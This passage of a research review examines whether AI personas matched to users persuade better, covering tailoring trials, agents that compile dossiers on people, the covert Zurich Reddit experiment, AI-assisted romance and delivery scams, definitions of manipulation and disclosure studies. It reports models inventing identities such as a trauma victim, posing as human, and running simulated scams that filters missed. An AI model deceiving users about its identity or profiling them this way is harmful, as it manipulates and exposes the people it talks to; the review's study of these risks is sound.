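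The effects shrank over time. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the shift produced by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by humans had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. AI also outperformed humans in a separate experiment that measured donations rather than survey answers. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

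### Trust and reliance

Most political trials test whether an AI can shift an opinion that people already hold. But people often ask chatbots about unfamiliar topics, where tailoring might matter more because they can't easily judge the arguments. Yazan and colleagues tested this with 407 people, using a scenario about a fictional city that needed flood barriers. Participants read an expert recommendation to set aside money for the project's risks and decided whether to approve it. An assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then presented arguments against the experts, and participants decided again.

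Every version of the assistant used the same counterarguments. One version offered to explain them through the user's job, studies or hobbies, and used analogies from that field. Another greeted the user warmly, praised her questions and added emojis. A third did both, and a fourth did neither.

The plain assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts most. Tailoring alone or warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive, while the two together made it about as persuasive as the plain version. Neither detectably changed whether people followed the assistant's advice in their decision. In all four groups, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. People who trusted the assistant more were more likely to be persuaded and to follow its advice, but tailoring did not affect persuasion by raising trust.

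Yazan and colleagues suggest that users tend to defer to an AI assistant over an expert. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because every participant heard the objections from an AI. People might have changed their decisions just as often after hearing the same objections from a person, especially because the experts had no chance to reply.

Tailoring did change people's decisions in Rahman and colleagues' experiment on choosing stocks, possibly because the personal information was more useful there. A person's household and work affect which investments suit them, but an analogy from their hobby doesn't help them judge whether a flood barrier will work.

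### Why the trials disagree

The choice of baseline explains much of the disagreement. The table includes only comparisons between a tailored AI and an untailored one.

| Trial | Format | Information used | Effect of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* | Advertisement | One personality trait | $117 more for a trip; no clear effect for sneakers |
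| Hackenburg and Margetts | Short text | One to nine personal details | 1.4 points lower, not significant |
| Salvi and colleagues | Debate | Six personal details | 48.7% higher odds, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Conversation | Initial opinion, sometimes with nine personal details | 0.43 points higher |
| Yazan and colleagues | Conversation | Job, studies or hobbies | Lower with a neutral tone |

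The results also depend on what researchers measure. Personality matching has worked most clearly on people's ratings of messages and the prices they say they would pay. Simchon and colleagues defend their use of ratings, which correlate with attitudes and intentions, but the less persuasive of two messages can still get the higher rating.

Hackenburg and Margetts thought that tailoring might help more in conversation than in a short text, but there is little evidence of this so far. Conversation makes an AI more persuasive whether or not it has the user's data, perhaps because even an untailored chatbot can respond to what the user has just said. If the user objects to the cost of a policy, the chatbot can address the cost. A profile collected beforehand would then add less.

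The choice of data may also explain why tailoring added little. According to Yazan and colleagues, Teeny and Matz expect tailoring to fail when it relies on characteristics that people don't consider important to themselves, and recommend using personality or moral values instead of demographics. This could explain Hackenburg and Margetts' result, but it fits less well with the small effect in the *Levers* experiments, where the models had people's own explanations of their opinions. None of the large political trials compared the effect on attitudes of an AI given a personality profile with that of an untailored version. Newer models might also make better use of personal data than the ones in those experiments, the most recent of which dates from early 2025.

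### What this means for a matched persona

In most of these trials, the apparent speaker stayed the same. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to pass for a human and adapt its tone, so the implied author may have varied a little, but the messages carried no name, face or claimed identity. Salvi's participants debated an anonymous opponent. A persona could make people more willing to believe the same arguments, and tailoring the arguments doesn't test that. The 0.43 points from the *Levers* experiments therefore don't estimate the similarity effect or set an upper limit on it.

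Two comparisons weakly suggest that resemblance is not what makes these systems persuasive. In the debates, humans appealed to similarity and told stories more than GPT-4 did, yet they were no more persuasive. When researchers slowed the AI systems down and shortened their messages, participants found them more human but moved less towards the systems' position. Neither comparison isolates resemblance, because the speakers also differed in how much information they provided.

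The second result does suggest a practical disadvantage of pretending to be a person. A sales agent that claims to be a widow in her sixties would be more believable if it typed like one, in short messages with pauses between them. But writing at human length and speed made the AI systems 4.2 points less persuasive, a loss about ten times as large as the gain from personal data in the *Levers* experiments. The agent could avoid that loss by admitting that it is software, but then it could no longer credibly claim to be a widow.

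A talking agent can't deliver information as quickly as a text chatbot, whatever persona it adopts, because 294 words take about two minutes to say at an ordinary pace. Its accent and apparent age might therefore matter more relative to its arguments, but this is a guess, because the experiments on speed and length used only text.

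## Can AI systems build matching personas at scale, and has anyone done it?

Software can already do each step in building a matched persona, though not reliably. Most documented cases of AI systems with invented identities come from fraud, foreign propaganda and one covert experiment. The people behind them usually chose an identity to suit the topic or the scheme, and only sometimes to suit the individual user.

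### The steps and how they fail

To match its persona to each user, a system has to estimate the user's traits, create a persona that fits them, present that persona, and track whether it worked. The shop selling washing machines, for example, would have to guess that its customer is a Spanish-speaking widow in her sixties, invent a woman with a similar life, give her a voice and a manner, and record whether customers like this one buy the warranty.

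The system can misjudge a user's traits, and the more traits it guesses, the more likely it is to get at least one wrong. If it guesses each of four traits correctly 85% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated, it gets all four right only 52% of the time.

A wrong guess can also reduce persuasion by more than a right guess increases it. In the invented example with young and old personas, a matched persona moved people 0.5 points further than a neutral one, and a mismatched persona moved them 1.5 points less. The system would have to guess right more than 75% of the time to beat the neutral persona. That threshold rises to 94% for the moderate liberals in Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues' study of political advertisements, because a matched message was 0.07 standard deviations more persuasive for them and a mismatched one was 1.05 less persuasive. Most wrong guesses would be less jarring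 than a conservative advertisement shown to a liberal, but a company unsure about a user may still do better with its ordinary assistant.

Even if the system estimates a customer's traits correctly, it still has to guess which persona would appeal to her. A model that knows only her age and language may fill in the rest from stereotypes, and talk about grandchildren to a retired engineer who never had children. Feedback corrects these mistakes slowly at a shop that sells washing machines, because people rarely buy one. The shop can't try several personas on the same customer, so it has to learn from people with similar data.

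A shop would need many customers to learn which persona sells better. If 10% of customers buy a warranty and a better persona would raise that to 10.5%, the shop would need about 58,000 customers per persona to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A companion app that talks with the same person every day could learn about that person individually, and much sooner.

The persona then has to stay consistent over many conversations, which is hard. This was one of the main engineering problems for Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), who built an agent that texted people for a week while posing as a human (*Love, Lies, and Language Models*). Their software summarised each day's chat, added typing delays and small typos, and kept the agent offline at night. Some participants still had moments of doubt, usually because their partner seemed to know about so many things.

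The last risk is that users discover the persona is fake, either by asking a question it can't answer or by comparing their conversations with someone else's. If the shop's agent tells a customer it is a widow and tells her neighbour it is a young football fan, one conversation between them would expose it.

### Looking a person up

A system can learn about a user by searching the web for her or by analyzing what she says. Searching requires her name or something that leads to it, but it can find facts she would never mention to a shop.

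Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built an agent that compiles a dossier on a person from sources that anyone can query online. They gave the agent and three professional investigators 88 questions about seven consenting volunteers, on matters such as their families, relationships and homes. The investigators answered 55% correctly in about four hours, at an average cost of $284, according to Antipov (2026), in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*. The agent matched their accuracy for $16 and reached 78% when it could spend $70. The sample was small, and the test favored the agent because the investigators could not interview witnesses or visit places as they normally would.

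The researchers had the agent write full dossiers on about 140 volunteers, at roughly $100 each. The 89 people who read their whole dossier and completed the survey rated its accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. The agent found details that a persona's invented life story could draw on. It worked out one volunteer's street and house number from the family's email domain, and it found that another's father had disappeared years earlier, which most of that volunteer's friends did not know.

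About 97% of the volunteers found at least one mistake, although only about 3% of the statements were judged false in a close check of 20 dossiers. In one case, the agent saw a Facebook page that a family had made for its cat and concluded that the cat was the volunteer's sister. A persona that tried to bond with the volunteer over having a sister would have repeated that mistake.

Planting false information doesn't seem to offer much protection. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted decoys about one volunteer, including an altered birth year and an invented girlfriend thanked in a paper's acknowledgements. The agent concluded that the volunteer was deliberately obscuring the truth. The invented girlfriend was the only decoy that had any effect, which was to make the agent spend 5% more on checking.

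### Inferring traits from what people write

A chatbot can also infer traits of a user whose name it doesn't know. In *Beyond Memorization* (2024), Staab, Vero and colleagues had language models guess traits such as age, sex, income and location from people's Reddit comments. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. However, human readers of the same profiles supplied the correct answers, so the figure mostly covers traits a careful person could also have worked out.

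A later experiment by Lermen and colleagues combined inference from conversation with web search. They used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published with some details removed. A model first profiled the speaker from a transcript, noting details such as field, education and signs of British English, and an agent then searched the web for someone who matched. It identified at least 9 of the 33 people analysed, according to The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes*. CyberScoop gives the result as 9 of 125, counting every transcript in the collection, which lowers the success rate from 27% to 7%.

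Customers asking about washing machines are harder to identify than scientists describing their research, but an agent doesn't need to identify a customer to match a persona to her. If she writes like a Spanish speaker and mentions that she has been sorting out her late husband's bills, the agent has most of the information it needs to choose one. Neither experiment had a model use such inferences to choose a persona and then try to persuade the same person.

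Compiling a dossier also costs more than inferring traits from the chat. A shop that makes $40 on a warranty can't spend $100 on a dossier, but it can infer traits at almost no extra cost. A fraudster who hopes to take someone's savings can afford both methods.

### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. When a reply succeeds, the poster awards it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had language models post more than 1,700 comments there without telling the forum's users or moderators.

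Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), compares three kinds of comment. For the personalised kind, one model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political leaning from earlier posts, and another wrote a reply using those guesses. Generic comments used only the post. The third kind came from a model trained further on comments that had won deltas, so that it would write more like the forum's successful members.

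About 18% of the personalised AI comments won a delta, compared with 17% of the generic ones, 9% of those in the forum's own style and roughly 3% of human comments. Guessing the poster's traits added almost nothing, as in the larger trials of message tailoring. Imitating the forum's style did worst of the three AI approaches, although the extra training might also have weakened the arguments.

The comparison with humans is less reliable than the comparison among the models, because the researchers assigned the three kinds of comment at random, while human users chose where to comment and how much effort to make. A delta is also a public statement by someone who had asked to be persuaded, so it may not reflect a lasting change of mind.

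The models invented identities as they wrote their comments. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. These identities gave the comments authority on the topic, whether or not they resembled the poster. The researchers did not assign the identities at random, so the study can't measure how much they helped or estimate the effect of similarity to the poster.

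In the spring of 2025, the researchers told the moderators what they had done. The moderators made it public and complained to the university. They objected that nobody had consented, that the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and that the bots had posed as victims of trauma to people who might have suffered the same thing. They also said the researchers had switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without consulting the ethics commission again. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the experiment impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the public needed to know what such systems could do. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

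The need for this knowledge is a weak defence of the covert experiment, because other researchers have studied persuasion with people who agreed to take part. OpenAI, for example, had contractors rate GPT-4o's arguments against human replies from the same forum. Linch reports that this put GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile, compared with the 98th for the covert comments, though the first figure measures ratings and the second measures deltas. Linch finds the covert result more realistic in one respect, since anyone using AI to manipulate people would also be willing to lie.

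### Propaganda from invented people

Foreign propagandists matched personas to their audiences before language models could help. Around the 2016 American election, staff of Russia's Internet Research Agency ran social media accounts that posed as American conservatives, Black activists and other partisans. They matched each persona to a whole group, so everyone who followed an account saw the same persona.

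The two best-known studies of the Russian Internet Research Agency's Twitter accounts found little sign that the accounts changed people's views. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) combined survey answers with data on what respondents could have seen on Twitter. Only 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, most of it among strong Republicans, and the study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2020) followed 1,239 American Twitter users in late 2017 and found that interacting with the accounts had no substantial effect on any of six political attitudes and behaviours.

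These results fit the idea that a persona that resembles its audience mostly attracts people who already agree with it. But neither study assigned exposure at random, and neither could rule out small effects or effects on other platforms. The accounts mostly broadcast messages, whereas a chatbot can answer each person's objections.

Language models have made influence operations cheaper, though not obviously more convincing. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that OpenAI's first report on these operations covered five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

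### Scams with a personal touch

Fraud provides the clearest evidence that people build personas around individuals. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside romance-baiting operations, in which scammers befriend or court someone by text for weeks before steering them into a fake investment. Workers first collect the target's name, age, job, city, family background and hobbies. They then mirror the target's interests and values and tell the target about an invented past.

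The basic persona often has a purpose other than resembling the target. One trafficking survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, because men would ask few questions about that business and the woman would not seem to be after their money. The operation designed this persona to be attractive and hard to catch out, and made her resemble the target later through the interests and beliefs she claimed to have.

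All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish and translate messages and to draft replies from the chat history. Most operations also used face-swapping software for brief video calls. None had automated the whole process, partly because forced labour was still cheaper than the software.

To test whether an AI could build a relationship alone, Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers text for seven days with two strangers, a person and an AI agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Participants trusted the AI more. On the last day, 46% (about ten people) installed an app that the AI recommended, while 18% (about four) installed one that the human recommended.

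Prada (2026) calls the human partner "a human scammer" in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds*. In the paper, the human partners are university staff with six hours of training who texted as part of their jobs. They may have been less motivated than a real scammer, or less attentive than the software, which replied carefully to everything. The two partners also recommended different kinds of app, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so part of the gap could reflect which app people wanted.

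The trial did not test matching either. The AI played one of two preset characters, a software engineer from Mumbai or a social media consultant from Delhi, and the character was always of the opposite gender to the participant. The AI seems to have won people over by listening. One participant said its interest "made me feel heard and understood". An agent whose persona has little in common with the user can apparently still build trust if it pays close attention to them.

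Some models invent an identity only when they need one to make a scam work. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) reports 1,200 simulated conversations in which ten commercial models offered a free item online and asked the buyer to pay for delivery in advance. The buyer paid in 61% of them. One wary type of buyer usually stopped the scam, but the models most willing to run it got around this by making up an identity. The same model played both seller and buyer in each conversation, so the success rate is weak evidence of how real buyers would respond. The models' willingness to lie is better evidence, because the researchers used ordinary instructions and did not try to disable the models' safeguards.

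The evidence on those safeguards is inconsistent. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) found that the leading models' protections held up against simulated romance scams. Medium-sized open models, which anyone can download and run, complied and were capable of running the scams, cutting the cost by more than 90% compared with human labour. If that holds outside the simulation, it removes the main obstacle that Gressel's interviewees described. Gressel and colleagues, by contrast, got two commercial models to pose as human with one instruction, and three popular content filters detected none of the scam conversations. However, their request to befriend someone looked innocent, and the models were older.

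Criminals already use AI personas at scale. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* reports Anthropic's finding that more than 4,700 AI personas on fake dating apps had interacted with 25,000 people. With that many personas, an app could match each user with an existing one instead of creating a new one. The figures don't show whether these apps chose personas for their resemblance to the user, or how many of the 25,000 people lost money.

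### Assistants, companions and sales agents

Legitimate companies openly adapt their products to users, but mostly in ways that fall short of persona tailoring. ChatGPT lets people choose among several preset personalities, and companion apps such as Replika let them design a companion's appearance. Users may choose a persona like themselves, but they do so knowingly, and the company hasn't disguised its product to win them over.

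Companies increasingly hold the information they would need to make that choice for her. Personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots work better the more they know about their user, according to AP's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026). Businesses can also buy profiling as a service. *Y Combinator "Customer Surveillance" Startup* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes Outlit, whose agents constantly watch other businesses' customers and compile dossiers on them. Neither kind of product changes who the agent appears to be, and a dossier on a business customer may only warn a salesman that the customer is about to cancel.

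A closer example comes from call centres. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Teleperformance, the largest operator, was using software from the start-up Sanas to soften its Indian staff's accents as they spoke to English-speaking customers. The software makes a speaker sound more like the listener, who may not know it is being used. But it adjusts a human voice for an entire market rather than for each listener, and it has an obvious use besides persuasion, making calls easier to follow.

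An AI voice agent could use the same kind of technology to adjust its accent for each caller. A company that did this to increase sales would have little reason to announce it, so a lack of announcements is weak evidence that nobody does. But a company that has a user's data and an adjustable voice hasn't necessarily combined them.

### Why the effects are hard to see outside experiments

Three commentators writing in late 2026 argue that AI systems have had little visible influence on public life, though one might expect more if these systems can out-argue champion debaters.

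Tadepalli looks at the American midterm elections, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of the spending, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because it concerns advertisements and because many things besides persuasion can cause polling errors. Tadepalli's more relevant example is a campaign that used AI chatbots to canvass voters by text message. Only 1.7% of the voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those who did stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is at most about one in 300 of the voters contacted.

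Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also sees attention as the main obstacle. Experimenters pay people to talk to a chatbot, but a campaign has to find people and keep them interested. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that an AI campaign would spend $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Running the chatbot costs very little, so most of the $48 to $75 must go toward getting people to talk to it.

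Linch reaches a similar conclusion about AI persuasion in general, rating AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional. The experiments suggest the upper end of that range or beyond, but Linch gives more weight to how little influence AI has visibly had in the world, while allowing for some notable exceptions.

Persona tailoring may go unnoticed because each user sees only their own version of the agent. No one has a public advertisement to complain about, and a half-point swing would be too small to detect in polls with a four-point error. The Reddit experiment gives this some support. Its bots argued for months with people who enjoy finding flaws in arguments, and the researchers reported that no user had accused the bots of being AI. However, Reddit said that its own systems had flagged many of the accounts.

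The difficulty of detecting covert personas can't fully explain the lack of evidence for large effects. In the eight-week experiment on stealth persuasion, researchers knew exactly which users had the covert chatbot and what it was trying to do, yet measured almost no shift in those users' views. A matched persona might have done better, but the difficulty of seeing large effects isn't evidence that they exist.

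The attention problem also affects some persuaders much more than others. A reply rate of 1.7% is too low for a political campaign, which needs thousands of votes, but a scammer who contacts 100,000 people would get 1,700 conversations and may need only a few victims. An online shop or a personal assistant hardly has the problem, because its users start the conversation.

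## When does adapting to a user become manipulation, and does disclosure help?

By most definitions of manipulation, an AI that answers a Spanish speaker in Spanish is not manipulating them, but one that invents a dead husband is. Definitions differ on whether it is manipulative to copy the user's accent or show a face of the user's ethnicity. Disclosure is the usual remedy, but experiments suggest that telling people they are talking to an AI does little to protect them. Telling them what the AI is trying to do works better, at least in political conversations.

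### What makes influence manipulative

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sets out several competing definitions, each of which has trouble with some familiar cases.

Some philosophers treat manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator gets someone to adopt a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or an exaggerated concern with something unimportant. This account covers most confidence tricks, but it doesn't obviously cover nagging or emotional blackmail, because the victims may understand exactly what is happening.

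Others say that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Taken literally, this definition covers little besides hypnosis and subliminal advertising as people imagine them. A looser version, which counts any influence that doesn't work by giving reasons, would make dressing up for a job interview manipulative.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Guilt trips are a problem for this view because they are often obvious. Joel Rudinow's definition can include them, since it covers both deception and playing on a supposed weakness, but then much depends on what counts as a weakness.

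An AI system can also arrive at a manipulative tactic that nobody chose. Suppose a shop's software tries out accents at random and keeps whichever one sells the most warranties to each kind of customer. Michael Klenk's account would cover this case even if nobody at the shop intended to exploit customers' loyalty to their home region. It defines manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the method shows them real reasons, and the software selects accents only by sales.

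*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI's output as manipulative if it is likely to change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. Rational persuasion relies instead on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. The paper also distinguishes harm caused by the process of persuasion from harm caused by its outcome, so manipulating a customer into buying a warranty can wrong her even if the warranty turns out to be good value.

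One ranking places deception among the riskiest mechanisms, building rapport in the middle and personalisation lowest. Persona tailoring can span all three. It is a form of personalisation, but it can also involve building rapport, by mirroring the user and appealing to similarity, and deception, by misrepresenting the AI's identity.

### Four ways of resembling the user

The table applies four of the definitions to the agent selling washing machines.

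| The agent | Deceives her? | Bypasses her reasoning? | Influences her covertly? | Plays on a weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks her language | No | No | No | No |
| Copies her dialect | If she infers a shared background | Only on the loose version | She hears the accent but doesn't know why it is there | Disputed |
| Shows a face of her ethnicity | If she thinks it belongs to someone | Only on the loose version | She sees the face but doesn't know why it is there | Disputed |
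| Claims a bereavement | If she believes it | Only on the loose version | She doesn't know the story is invented | Yes, if she is grieving |

El-Sayed and colleagues argue that presenting arguments in a language or technical vocabulary that the listener can't understand isn't rational persuasion. An agent that explained the warranty only in English would therefore treat the customer worse than one that spoke her language.

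Every synthetic voice has some accent, so the shop has to choose one, but it doesn't have to choose the one with the most influence over this customer. The need to choose is therefore a poor defence of the copied dialect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence with the example of a crowded train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door.

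Human sales assistants adjust their speech too, and few people would call that manipulation. But an assistant who slips back into her home accent is really from that place, and an AI agent that uses the same accent isn't from anywhere.

Users can form more specific expectations when a persona's face matches their identity. A Black patient may reasonably expect a Black doctor to understand him better, but he has no reason to expect this of an avatar. An obviously drawn face labelled as software is less deceptive than a photographic one with a surname. Secretly blending the user's own face into the persona's, as in the experiments on voters, is the clearest case of hidden influence, since none of the participants noticed.

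The definitions also disagree about the agent's invented bereavement. If the customer believes the story, the agent hasn't literally bypassed her reasoning, because she is reasoning sensibly from a false premise. Massimo Renzo's account fits this case better. He argues that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons to make them respond badly. If she knows that software can't be widowed, the story doesn't deceive her. It might still make her easier to persuade because she is grieving, and then the strongest objection is that the shop is exploiting a weakness.

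Alan Strudler considers an influence manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of how it works. Researchers can partly test for this by telling a customer why the agent has her accent. If the accent then no longer influences her, its effect probably depended on her not knowing the reason. The test is imperfect because a warning can also make people discount good arguments.

### The case for matching

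Adaptation can help people understand and use a service. A patient who finds a familiar voice less intimidating may ask more questions and so make a better decision. Better communication may similarly explain why Black patients in Oakland accepted more screening from Black doctors. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that people also seek out persuasion in coaching and weight management, and argue that a speaker may even have a responsibility to fit rational arguments to the listener.

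Users can also choose the persona themselves. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable behaviour in AI assistants, counts invented personal details as a fault unless the user has asked for role-play or a character with a backstory. Someone who sets up a fictional widow to talk to knows the widow is invented. But she hasn't agreed to everything the company might do with the character, such as having it recommend insurance later.

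A seller that chooses the persona will presumably choose one that serves the seller. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose a book from the catalogue to receive. Among people using a search page that moved sponsored books towards the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot told to promote them. Because the sponsored books were picked at random, there was no reason to expect them to suit readers better than the rest.

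The chatbot had no matched persona, so the experiment shows only how far an agent can steer people on a seller's behalf. Fewer than a quarter of the people it steered noticed any bias. When offered a dollar instead of the book, they kept the book about as often as people in the other groups. Customers' satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an agent has served them well.

A good product doesn't justify the invented story, even if everyone gains from the sale, because the agent can explain in Spanish why the product is good without claiming to have lost a husband.

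The case for adapting a persona to make users comfortable is strongest in health care, where a false persona could also do the most damage. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) warns that pretending to share users' experiences could create undue trust or discourage them from seeking professional help. Its experiment used career counselling, where the persona claimed to have experienced workload and other professional problems. The paper distinguishes this from high-stakes settings such as grief counselling.

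### Stereotypes and borrowed trust

To design a persona that imitates a member of a group, a designer has to decide what members of that group are like. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated users, warns that combining identity traits into caricatured personas could entrench stereotypes. A shop would risk this if it gave every older Spanish-speaking customer an agent who talks about grandchildren and church. A customer who met only her own agent might think it was a clumsy attempt to be personal, and not realize that the shop treats everyone in her group this way.

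Imitation can also put off the people it is meant to attract. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), speakers of African American English preferred a chatbot that wrote standard English to one that imitated their dialect, and they relied on it more. Users of queer slang had no strong preference between a standard chatbot and one that used the slang. The paper suggests that Black participants may have felt that the imitation encroached on Black cultural spaces. They may also have preferred standard English because they expect it from software.

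Critics can object to a synthetic member of a group even when users like it, because it benefits from trust it didn't earn. People may trust a Black doctor or a fellow widow partly because other members of the group have treated them well, and those members have reputations to lose if they abuse that trust. If a synthetic persona misleads someone, the next real person who says "I've been through this too" may be trusted less. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises a related worry about a market in which AIs try to acquire "authenticity" from the most vulnerable people.

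The objection is weaker when the group has a real part in the service. A clinic might ask its Black doctors to write and voice an assistant for their own patients, and the doctors would then be answerable for what it said. Avoiding matched personas doesn't make a service neutral either, since an avatar with any human face will resemble some users more than others. Experiments on AI personas also appear not to have measured the predicted suspicion of real group members.

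### Saying "this is an AI"

The simplest disclosure is a label. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

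The messages raised support by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96) and 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label (−2.89 to 0.80). Almost 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain why the label made so little difference. Older readers were an exception, responding about 3 points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

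The messages were impersonal and based on evidence, so it probably mattered less who wrote them. Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to reduce persuasion more when appeals sound more human. A widow's story depends on the widow being real, so an AI label should weaken it more than it weakens an argument about student athletes.

Labeling a message as AI-written seems to affect how people rate it more than it affects their views. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when told that an AI had written them. In another experiment it describes, disclosure made little difference to ratings when the messages matched the reader's personality. That suggests tailoring might offset some of the drop in ratings that disclosure causes.

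A label also adds little when people already know they are talking to a chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. It moved them 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and 13.1 with a prominent AI label. At least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked with a chatbot.

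### Saying what the AI is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave another group the same label and also showed them the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method, and an order to conceal its goal. Seeing the instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points. People also found the conversation more manipulative and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign, which helps explain why a campaign might not volunteer this information.

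The experiment can't show which part of the notice mattered. Participants already knew that a campaign was behind the chatbot, so learning that it had been told to conceal its goal may have had the most effect. The drop also doesn't prove that the chatbot had manipulated people in Strudler's sense. Its instructions were to use facts and evidence, and people who saw the notice may have discounted some sound arguments.

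A vaguer warning can also reduce persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that chatbots can be prompted to persuade or manipulate people and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the shift in people's views by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). In one of the two experiments, also telling some participants which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference.

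The chatbot mostly argued against people's starting positions, so some of the shift in the unwarned group was probably regression to the mean. A warning can't reduce regression to the mean, so it may have cut actual persuasion by more than half. General trust in AI didn't fall significantly.

Disclosure looked less effective in a shopping experiment. When Salvi and colleagues warned people that the chatbot would promote some books and marked those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one, compared with 61.2% without the warning. The difference wasn't statistically significant, although the data were also consistent with a fall of 12 points. Shoppers may be used to sponsored products, or may not mind which of several appealing books they get. If a customer choosing a warranty also has no firm opinion to defend, disclosure may protect her less than the political results suggest.

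### Saying that a message was tailored

*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest wording to a notice about resemblance. In three studies of 432 to 669 people each, participants rated political advertisements, some of which matched their level of openness to new experiences. Before half of the matching advertisements, a pop-up warned of possible targeting. In the later two studies, it said the advertisement "appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you".

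People rated the matching advertisements as more persuasive than the others, and the pop-up made no meaningful difference. Each study had at least a 94% chance of detecting a 5% drop in ratings, so small samples probably don't explain why the pop-up had no meaningful effect. But the researchers measured perceived persuasiveness, and the advertisements had no visible speaker whom the reader might start to distrust.

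How a message is targeted may matter more than whether it is targeted. The Intercept describes a Harvard Business School experiment that showed people versions of an advertisement that differed only in the explanation of why they were seeing it. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021) reports that such research shows advertisements work less well when people learn that the advertiser used information from other sites or inferred things they hadn't disclosed. Telling a customer "we chose this voice for you" might therefore have little effect, but telling them "we worked out that your husband died" might lead them to end the conversation.

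*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of disclosure in a small experiment. Twenty-four people in virtual reality headsets argued with a chatbot that sometimes received their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to adapt its tone. While the sensing was secret, people rated the adaptive chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale than the non-adaptive one. After the researchers revealed the sensing, the gap fell to 0.33 points.

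The drop is weaker support for disclosure than it seems, because disclosure always came halfway through the session and tiredness or familiarity could also explain the change. There was also no clear evidence that disclosure reduced the adaptive chatbot's advantage in changing people's views. Users might come to think less of an adaptive agent while it continues to influence them.

### Training the user

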